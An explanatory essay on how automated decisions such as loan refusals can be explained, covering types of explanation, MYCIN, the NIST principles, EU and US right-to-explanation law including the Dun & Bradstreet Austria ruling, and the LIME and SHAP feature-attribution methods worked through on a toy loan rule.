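# Explaining how an automated system reached a particular decision

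## What it means to explain one automated decision

Explaining an automated decision means answering a question such as why a computer system refused someone's loan application. A decision is automated if the system settles the case without a person meaningfully weighing it. Similar questions arise when software flags a medical scan or a chatbot answers a query. Programmers have been building explanation facilities into software since the 1970s. Philosophers and psychologists had been studying explanation long before that, and lawyers took up the subject when European data-protection law raised the prospect of a right to an explanation. These groups still do not share a definition of explanation.

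Explaining an automated decision means describing how the system took one set of inputs and arrived at one conclusion. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from explaining how a system works in general, which a person can do without mentioning any particular case, much as one explains how gravity works or how to bake a cake. Specialists call an account of a single output a local explanation.

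An automated system makes its decision with a model, a rule that turns the facts of a case into a score, a label or a text. Each recorded fact that the model takes as input, such as income, is called a feature. People sometimes write the rule by hand, but often a computer derives it from past cases. The result may be a neural network, which is a very large number of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each step multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts these weights, called the network's parameters, until the outputs fit those past cases.

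A model is a black box when people cannot follow its path from input to output. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, says this can happen because the observer has no access to the model's workings, or has access but finds them too complex to interpret. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on the observer, since a secret system may be clear to the company that built it. Explanations of black boxes are usually post-hoc, meaning that they come after the output, from a separate procedure or a further question to the system. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. Sokol and Flach also list seventeen terms, including "transparency" and "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably and without defining them.

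### A loan rule one line long

Consider a lender whose model has two features. J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not. S is 1 if the applicant has savings and 0 if not. The model is

score = 50 + 15J + 5S + 20JS

and the lender grants a loan at 70 or above. Everyone starts with 50 points. A job adds 15, savings add 5, and the last term adds another 20 only for an applicant who has both.

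| Steady job | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | no | 65 | refused |
| no | yes | 55 | refused |
| yes | yes | 90 | approved |

The applicant has neither a job nor savings, scores 50 and is refused. The lender would still have refused an applicant with savings alone, who would have scored 55, or with a job alone, which carries more points but would have brought the score only to 65. If a reason has to be something that would have changed the decision by itself, then neither lack was a reason. That can't be right, because an applicant with both gets the loan with 20 points to spare. Either lack was also enough by itself to cause a refusal.

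Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently (or two different ones alike). For the loan rule, these questions have different answers. The main factors were the job and the savings, but changing either one alone would not have changed the decision. An applicant with only a job looks similar to one with a job and savings, yet only the second gets the loan, because of savings, the feature that carries the fewest points on its own. To put a number on how much each lack contributed, one must first choose how to divide the 20 joint points, for example by using Shapley values, a method from game theory.

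### Cause, contrast, justification and advice

The rule is fully visible, so anything unclear comes from the question. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" could want any of at least four things: the cause of the output, a contrast with another outcome, a justification, or advice.

The cause is whatever produced the output. In this case the system read J = 0 and S = 0, computed 50 and compared it with 70. That is a complete account of what happened, but the applicant could not learn from it whether a job would help or why a lender should care about savings.

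A contrast compares the outcome with another one. Suppose the applicant, who scored 50, has a sister who was also refused but scored 65. The sister's steady job fully explains the difference between their scores. It is still bad advice for the applicant, because finding a job would only raise the score to 65, and the application would be refused again.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which may leave out how the system made it. The lender might show from its records that people with neither a job nor savings often fail to repay. That could be a good reason to refuse them even if whoever wrote the rule chose 15, 5 and 20 arbitrarily. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) applies justification to the whole model. On this view, experts have to establish whether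 the model is reliable and fair across everybody it scores, which an ordinary applicant could not check. The paper acknowledges an opposing view, that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. The opposing view has some merit, since a model that is right on average is still wrong about some people, and the applicant wants to know about their own case.

Advice covers how to get a better result next time. Researchers call this recourse, and it assumes that the refusal was correct. Here the advice is to find a steady job and build up savings, which would work but wouldn't show the applicant whether the rule is defensible. An applicant who thinks the lender got it wrong needs grounds for contestation, a challenge to the decision itself. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one.

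Some explanations serve more than one of these purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) name three aims an explanation can serve for the person affected: understanding the decision, contesting it, and getting a different one in future. They propose a single form of statement to serve all three. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This statement provides both a contrast and advice, but it doesn't address whether £45,000 is a sensible threshold.

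An explanation that names a true cause can also fail as advice under real rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US public housing regulations. A family has net assets above $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars admission. Given the rules and the application, a language model (a neural network that produces text) correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit, it would still be refused because it owns the home.

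The loan rule works the same way. Without a job the score cannot pass 55, and without savings it cannot pass 65, so lacking either one is enough to block the loan. To find out how common this is, Arunkumar checked every combination of facts that the encoded rules distinguish in seven rule systems, taken from software access control and from US programmes for food assistance, housing and student aid. In six of the seven, 95 to 100 percent of the refusals with two or more separate reasons could not be reversed by changing only the facts cited in any one reason. In the seventh, the reasons had a fact in common, so changing that fact removed all of them. These are shares of possible cases, and real applicants will not be spread evenly over them. Still, 3,246 of the 3,428 possible refusals under the student-aid rules had more than one reason, so the problem is not unusual. Arunkumar then had twenty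 language models explain refusals with several reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 percent cited only facts that the person could have changed in any way and still been refused.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller suspected that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another they had in mind (the foil).

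People usually leave the foil unstated. In one of Miller's examples, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but it is useless if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. The refused applicant could likewise mean "why did I not get the loan", "why did my neighbour get one", or "why did I get one last year and not now", and a lender who guesses wrong will give a true answer to the wrong question. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, think that a foil is not always present. In their view, people sometimes ask only how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when they are surprised. Someone who expected a loan and was refused is presumably surprised, and so asking a contrastive question.

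Knowing the foil, the alternative that the actual decision is being compared with, makes a decision easier to explain, because the explanation only has to cover the difference between the two cases. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs. The explanation can leave out eyes, wings and stingers, though a full account of what makes something a beetle would need them.

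Miller also finds that explanations are selective and social. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, with predictable biases, and fit the choice to what they think the other person already knows. Suppose a loan officer is explaining refusals to two applicants with identical features, both refused under the same rule. Knowing that the first starts a steady job on Monday, the officer would sensibly mention only the savings, because the job will bring the score to 65 and savings would then lift it to 90. Knowing that the second is about to inherit some money, the officer would mention only the job.

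From this, Miller concludes that displaying the chain of causes behind an output does not explain it, since most readers could not turn the chain into an answer. But whoever selects the causes to present may have their own aims. Miller notes that if the goal is to win someone's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces might serve better than the true one, and a lender that wants fewer complaints has that goal. Researchers therefore distinguish between plausibility, which is how right an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what produced the output.

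### Readable rules and unreadable ones

Expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied, could be read like the loan rule, though they were longer. A group at Stanford developed one of them, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on identifying infections and choosing drugs. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

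*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program stored each goal it was pursuing, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed, in English, the rule that had prompted the question, the conditions of that rule it had already established, and the one it had not yet resolved. The doctor could type HOW to see which rules had established a condition. If the doctor had supplied the fact, the program showed "You said so" and the number of the question.

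The rules MYCIN printed were the ones that had produced its conclusion, so they were hard to improve on as an account of the cause, but users still got bad answers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, describes simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. MYCIN also lacked the reasons behind some of its rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to use the rules to teach medical students and running into cases like the one against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print that rule but couldn't explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had entered that information. Some things a student might ask about had no medical reason at all, such as the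 order of MYCIN's questions, which often followed the order in which people had entered the rules.

A neural network has no list of rules to print. The open language models in Arunkumar's test have between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download such a model and look up every parameter, but they would learn very little, because a single parameter has no meaning a reader could recognise. One could store every step of the computation behind one answer, as MYCIN stored its rules, but the steps would be multiplications and additions, without labels for recognisable factors such as "steady job".

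The ambiguity of the question and the unreadability of the rule are therefore separate difficulties, and progress on one does not reduce the other. If a perfect tool made a network as readable as the loan rule, somebody would still have to find out whether the applicant wanted a cause, a contrast, a justification or advice. A lender who knows exactly which question the applicant is asking still cannot answer it if the model is a network that nobody can read.

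### NIST's four principles

In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Under the first principle, Explanation, the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process. This principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter reading "you did not meet our criteria" might satisfy it. The Meaningful principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, and Explanation Accuracy requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output. Under Knowledge Limits, the system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and with sufficient confidence in its output. For example, a program for identifying birds should respond to a photograph of an apple by reporting that it found no bird.

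Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender may correctly refuse someone who would never have repaid but give a false reason, or it may accurately describe how its system reached a mistaken refusal.

Phillips and colleagues also concede that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. The conflict is mild for the loan rule, since "you need both a steady job and savings" omits the points but loses little accuracy. For a large network, any explanation short enough for a letter omits nearly all of the computation. Phillips and colleagues let the level of detail vary with the audience, which is reasonable, but they set no limit on how much an explanation may omit before it stops being accurate. In 2021 they described the measures of explanation accuracy as still in development.

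Miller uses "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but NIST's later *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes them. It ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" the system made a decision and interpretability to "why". The document is part of a framework that NIST is now revising.

None of the four principles requires that acting on an explanation change the outcome. The language model explained the public-housing refusal in plain English, citing a rule that really had barred the family. Its account would arguably meet all of NIST's requirements for an explanation, but the family would still not get the housing by acting on it.

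## Why explanations are demanded when no person makes the decision

When a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant can ask why and follow up with more questions. The officer can work out what the applicant wants to know, and may learn that the savings record is out of date. Automation removes that conversation. The applicant gets a prewritten letter, and the lender's staff may have nothing to add because none of them weighed the case.

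Automation also makes it harder to say who is answerable. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis studied the Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines, and found that discretion had moved from the caseworkers who once handled each file to the systems' designers. A designer who sets a threshold at 70 decides thousands of cases without considering any individual applicant.

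An official can also notice that a case is odd. Suppose the applicant with neither job nor savings starts a steady job on Monday and has just inherited some money that has yet to arrive. A loan officer might hold the file for a week, but the loan rule has only J and S to go on, and today both are 0. Sometimes the oddity lies in the rule itself. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), describes how programmers in Colorado entered more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. The system went on to refuse public health insurance to patients with breast and cervical cancer, on the basis of income and asset limits that no law authorised. A caseworker who knew the law might have caught this at the first such patient. (Officials often fall short of all this too, which is a separate matter.)

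An explanation gives the applicant something to question, but it doesn't provide a person who will listen to the questions or change the result. European legislators have therefore usually paired explanation with a right to have a person review the case.

### Two moral arguments for explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral claim to explanations, whatever the law provides. She bases this claim on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes both preparing for a decision and responding to it afterwards. An applicant who knows that the lender requires both a job and savings can arrange to have both before applying. After the decision, an applicant who knows the rule can spot that the lender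 misapplied it, or that it is unfair, and can hold somebody responsible.

The second premise is that lenders, employers and welfare offices hold a lot of power over people who cannot easily go elsewhere, so the interest is important enough to give those institutions a duty. The third is that nobody can advocate for themselves in this way without knowing how the rules work and what is supposed to justify them. If institutions can supply that knowledge at a reasonable cost, people have a right to it.

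I expect a lender's lawyer to attack the third premise. A refused applicant could leave the checking to a regulator or consumer group that would understand the model far better, much as airline passengers leave the maintenance log to inspectors. This is a fairly good answer for the backward-looking part of the interest. It is a much weaker answer for planning, since no inspector can decide for the applicant whether to save up or look for work. However, planning also requires the rule to stay the same. If the lender retrains its model every month, an accurate explanation of a refusal in March may be useless by June. Vredenburgh's argument then seems to support the more demanding conclusion that institutions should decide by rules people can know in advance, not just explain their decisions afterward.

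Selbst and Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), examine another reason for wanting explanations, which is to check whether a rule makes sense. As they reconstruct the reasoning, it is roughly that a rule governing people's chances in life should rest on good grounds, and people must be able to inspect the rule to judge those grounds. If they see that a lending rule counts savings, for example, they ask whether savings are plausibly related to repaying a loan. If they can think of no connection, they suspect that the rule is arbitrary or that it discriminates through a stand-in for race or sex.

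Selbst and Barocas doubt the last step because it relies on intuition. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected, so a sound rule can look senseless. Intuition can also lead people to accept a bad rule. "People with savings repay more often" sounds so reasonable that few readers would ask why savings are worth 5 points and not 50. Selbst and Barocas want firms to document how they built the model and why they made their choices, which a description of the finished rule doesn't show. But firms have an incentive to make these accounts flattering, so someone outside the firm would have to check them.

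Under Vredenburgh's argument, the applicant needs a short account to act on, but under the other, an expert needs a long record to check the rule's grounds. The EU's highest court had to deal with both needs in a dispute over a phone contract.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

A woman identified in the judgment as CK wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide it. The agency sued, claiming that trade secrecy covered anything beyond what it had already told her.

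According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK little more than her score and the fact that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency supplied nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court then found clear signs that the agency's account was false. The information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for €10 a month.

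An expert appointed by the Vienna court drew up a minimum list of what CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had scored on each factor
- the intervals within which the formula treats different data alike.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

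On 27 February 2025, the judges ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation", and that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. They reasoned that the right is meant to help people use their other GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that CK could do neither properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The explanation therefore has to be concise and easy to understand, and it must let CK tell which of her data the agency used.

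This is also why handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court ruled out both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. A company can't use complexity as an excuse either. Miller had already reached much the same view of causal chains, drawing on the psychology of explanation.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept, as a sufficient explanation, a statement of how far a variation in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, though the Court offered it as one possibility and prescribed no method. The loan rule shows how such a statement can mislead. A lender that varied one fact at a time could truthfully report that neither a job nor savings would have changed the result, and the applicant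 might well conclude that the case was hopeless.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. This mattered in CK's case because the agency's first account seems to have described a different result from the one that lost her the contract. The Court held that the agency must explain that discrepancy too. It did not hold that CK must receive the expert's list of other people's scores.

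Officials do most of the checking instead. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law precludes such a blanket rule. This resembles the division of labour in the objection to Vredenburgh, where the applicant gets a short account and an expert tests it. It works only if the regulator or the judge has the time and skill to test the account, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert before it could even say what information CK was missing.

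### Which firm made the decision

The phone operator refused CK, but the agency produced the score. The Court of Justice had already dealt with this division of roles in *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the applicant. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only prepared them.

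The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency that produced the score would owe no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender would owe one that it generally could not give because it didn't know how the agency had arrived at the score.

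"Draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A lender clearly draws strongly on a score if it refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, but probably doesn't if its staff read the score alongside payslips and bank statements and often overrule it. If it doesn't, neither the lender nor the firm that supplied the score has made a solely automated decision, even though a poor score may have been the deciding factor.

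Many decisions pass through longer chains than this. One firm may sell the data, another may supply the model, and the lender may choose the threshold. The applicant's sister, who has a job but no savings, scored 65. If the lender raised its threshold from 60 to 70 last spring, she was refused only because of that change, and the firm that built the model may not know about it. The lender may not know why a job is worth 15 points. If the supplier has since replaced the model without keeping the old version, nobody can rerun her application to find out what would have changed the result. A legal duty on one firm does little good unless its contracts oblige the others to keep their records and share them.

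### Three European rights and when they apply

In lending, CK's right now overlaps with two others. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually known as the Consumer Credit Directive, entitles borrowers to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and request a review. After a rejection, the lender must tell them without delay that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

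*Article 86* of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a broader right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals and many hiring and education systems. The person affected can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision".

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
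|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The controller of the processing | The lender | The organisation using the system |
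| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and envisaged consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national law | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules on what is high-risk wait until 2 December 2027 |

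The conditions that trigger each right matter more than the small differences in wording. The lender whose staff read scores next to payslips may fall outside the GDPR right, but the directive covers it because the directive requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. Article 86 also covers cases where a person made the final decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a borrower will seldom need it. A job applicant has no equivalent of the credit directive and may need it more. The one-line loan rule, if people wrote it, would probably not count as AI under the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The GDPR makes no such exception.

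Member states had until November 2025 to pass the laws the directive requires and must apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Lenders' new duties began in Finland on that day (Demokraatti, *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt*, 2026). Spain was late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported on 2 October that Brussels had given the country two months to adapt its rules. If a state has not passed the law, consumers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender, so for now the right may depend on where the borrower lives.

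In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, those sections now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, sets no separate date for it. It therefore falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, 16 months before the postponed sections.

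On paper, the right already applies. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet cover anything. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to a published list of uses, and that legislators who postponed so much else chose not to postpone Article 86. I find the applicant's reading slightly more natural, but the text allows either.

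Even on that reading, the right is weak for now. The postponed sections also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them, and the duty on suppliers to give their customers the information needed to interpret its output. Until December 2027, someone may have a right to an explanation but never learn that such a system was involved, and a lender may have to give an explanation without its supplier having any duty under the Act to help. Once the postponed rules start, suppliers can keep selling systems already on the market without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. Some older scoring systems could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

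### Specific reasons in US law, and newer rules elsewhere

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from saying only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter saying only "you did not meet our criteria" would be unlawful, though it might satisfy NIST's first principle.

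The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders may choose the reasons, for example, by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who just passed. Under the loan rule, everyone who passes has both a job and savings, so a letter to the applicant who scored 50 would list the lack of each. Both reasons are correct, but the applicant could easily think that fixing just one might help.

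Lenders then began to use models too complex for anyone to pick out the reasons with confidence. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), said in a circular that lenders using such models must still give specific reasons. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In its next circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using the checklist of reasons on the Bureau's own sample forms may not tick a box that does not accurately describe why they refused credit.

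The CFPB withdrew both circulars effective 12 May 2025, in a notice that withdrew many guidance documents at once (CFPB, 2025). Both are listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. As far as I can see, a lender that cannot identify its reasons is still breaking the law. But lenders no longer have official guidance to that effect, and applicants have lost a document they could have cited.

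The UK and California have changed their rules more recently. In the UK, the main changes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which should stop a company from avoiding the rules by having an employee click "approve". In California, businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions must comply with the state's privacy regulations from January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output.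 The California rules may help borrowers less than tenants or job applicants, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that a federal statute already covers.

### Whether anyone can deliver what these laws require

*The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score*, an article on how the three EU laws fit together, calls the right to an explanation "one of the most contentiously discussed topics" in EU data protection law. For years the dispute was over whether the right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a specific decision only in its non-binding preamble, and the binding articles require only general information about how a system works. The Court of Justice has since ruled that the right exists.

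A more practical objection remains, which is that the available methods cannot deliver what such rights promise. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues this, and a 2026 paper on "justifiable AI" in credit scoring makes a similar complaint. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that different explanation methods, and different settings of the same method, can give different accounts of one output, and that often no fact about the model shows which is right. A lender who expects a complaint can pick the account that suits it best, and the applicant has no way to tell. Edwards and Veale worry in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that even good explanations leave the work of policing companies to individuals, most of whom have neither the time nor the expertise for it.

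In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that information is meaningful if it lets a person exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. On this view, nobody has to supply a full causal account of a neural network. The Court later took a similar position in CK's case, rejecting a complete description of every step and accepting an explanation a customer could use.

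How far this reply succeeds depends on the law in question. The Court's suggestion about variations holds up well. A lender can change the facts in an application, run the model again and see whether the result changes, and a regulator with the same version of the model can repeat the test. Neither needs to understand the network's internal arithmetic. A statement about whether different facts would have changed the result can be true or false, though it will rarely prove that the original decision was wrong.

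The American "principal reasons" and the "main elements" of Article 86 are harder to give, because somebody has to decide which factors mattered most. Even the loan rule doesn't settle that. A lender could credit all the joint points to savings and call savings the main factor without misstating any number in the rule.

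## Explaining a decision by the weight of each input

A feature attribution assigns each feature a number showing how much that feature pushed a particular output up or down. For the refused applicant, it might be "job −25, savings −15". A lender can then list the features with the most negative numbers in the refusal letter as the main reasons. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues describe this as common practice among companies required to explain their decisions, and argue that it can undermine the consumers those requirements exist to protect.

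The loan rule doesn't determine how to divide its 20 joint points, so an attribution method needs its own convention. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, use different conventions. Both can work on a black box because they only require feeding it cases and recording the outputs.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. The procedure has four steps:

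1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, greying out patches of a picture or changing facts in a loan application.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Pick a few features and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, that is, a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each feature.

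The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the real model near this one case, and its points per feature are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the real model's output and π(z) is the weight. A limit on the number of features keeps g short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. The researchers confirmed the problem in the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. The attribution was useful here because it gave the researchers something they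 could check.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear surrogate will fit it well.

### Shapley values and SHAP

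SHAP comes from a game theory problem in which several players must divide a prize they win together, and the size of the prize depends on who takes part. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed adding the players one at a time, crediting each with the amount the prize grows when they join, and averaging that amount over every possible joining order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players. The prize is the difference between the output for this case and the output for a baseline, the comparison case. Other researchers had already applied Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same additive form, and they named their own version SHAP. For feature i out of n features, the Shapley value is

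φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every group T of the other features, and |T| is the number of features in the group. v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T have the applicant's values. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds to the output when it joins T. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in T come before i.

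The appeal of the formula lies in its axioms, the rules that a fair division should obey. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list four:

- **Efficiency:** the numbers add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal numbers.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
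- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's number is the sum of its numbers in those two.

Only Shapley values satisfy all four requirements. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different set, which includes one they call consistency. It requires that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They argued that only one attribution of the additive form meets their requirements. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) objects that they did not prove this, although they cited older proofs from game theory.

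Exact calculation is rarely practical, because every added feature doubles the number of groups, and thirty features form more than a billion. Most models also cannot run with some inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps with values from other people's records and average the results. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the groups and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. They worked out weights, different from LIME's usual ones, that make the fit yield Shapley values. Shapley values are easier to calculate for some kinds of model. In a linear model with unrelated features, for example, the Shapley value is the feature's points multiplied by its distance from the average.

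SHAP is still the standard tool nearly a decade after it was introduced. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) is mostly about SHAP's flaws, but it calls SHAP the best-known attribution method and describes its uses as ubiquitous.

### The refused loan in numbers

The applicant scored 50, which is 40 points less than someone with both a job and savings, who scored 90. Removing the job first lowers the score from 90 to 55, a loss of 35, and then removing the savings lowers it by another 5. In the opposite order, removing the savings lowers the score by 25 (from 90 to 65), and removing the job lowers it by 15 (from 65 to 50). Averaged over the two orders, the missing job accounts for 25 points of the difference and the missing savings for 15.

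The axioms give the same answer in fewer steps. Additivity lets us split the rule into 15J, 5S and 20JS and deal with each part separately. By the dummy axiom, the 15 points go to the job and the 5 to savings, because the other feature has no effect in each of those parts. The joint 20 points depend on the two features in the same way, so symmetry and efficiency give each feature 10, an equal split that is a convention of Shapley values.

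The applicant scored 15 points less than the sister, who has a job but no savings and scored 65. The whole shortfall is due to the job. Savings get 0 because neither of them has any. If the baseline is instead the average score of all four possible applicants, which is also 65, the 15-point shortfall splits into 10 for the job and 5 for savings.

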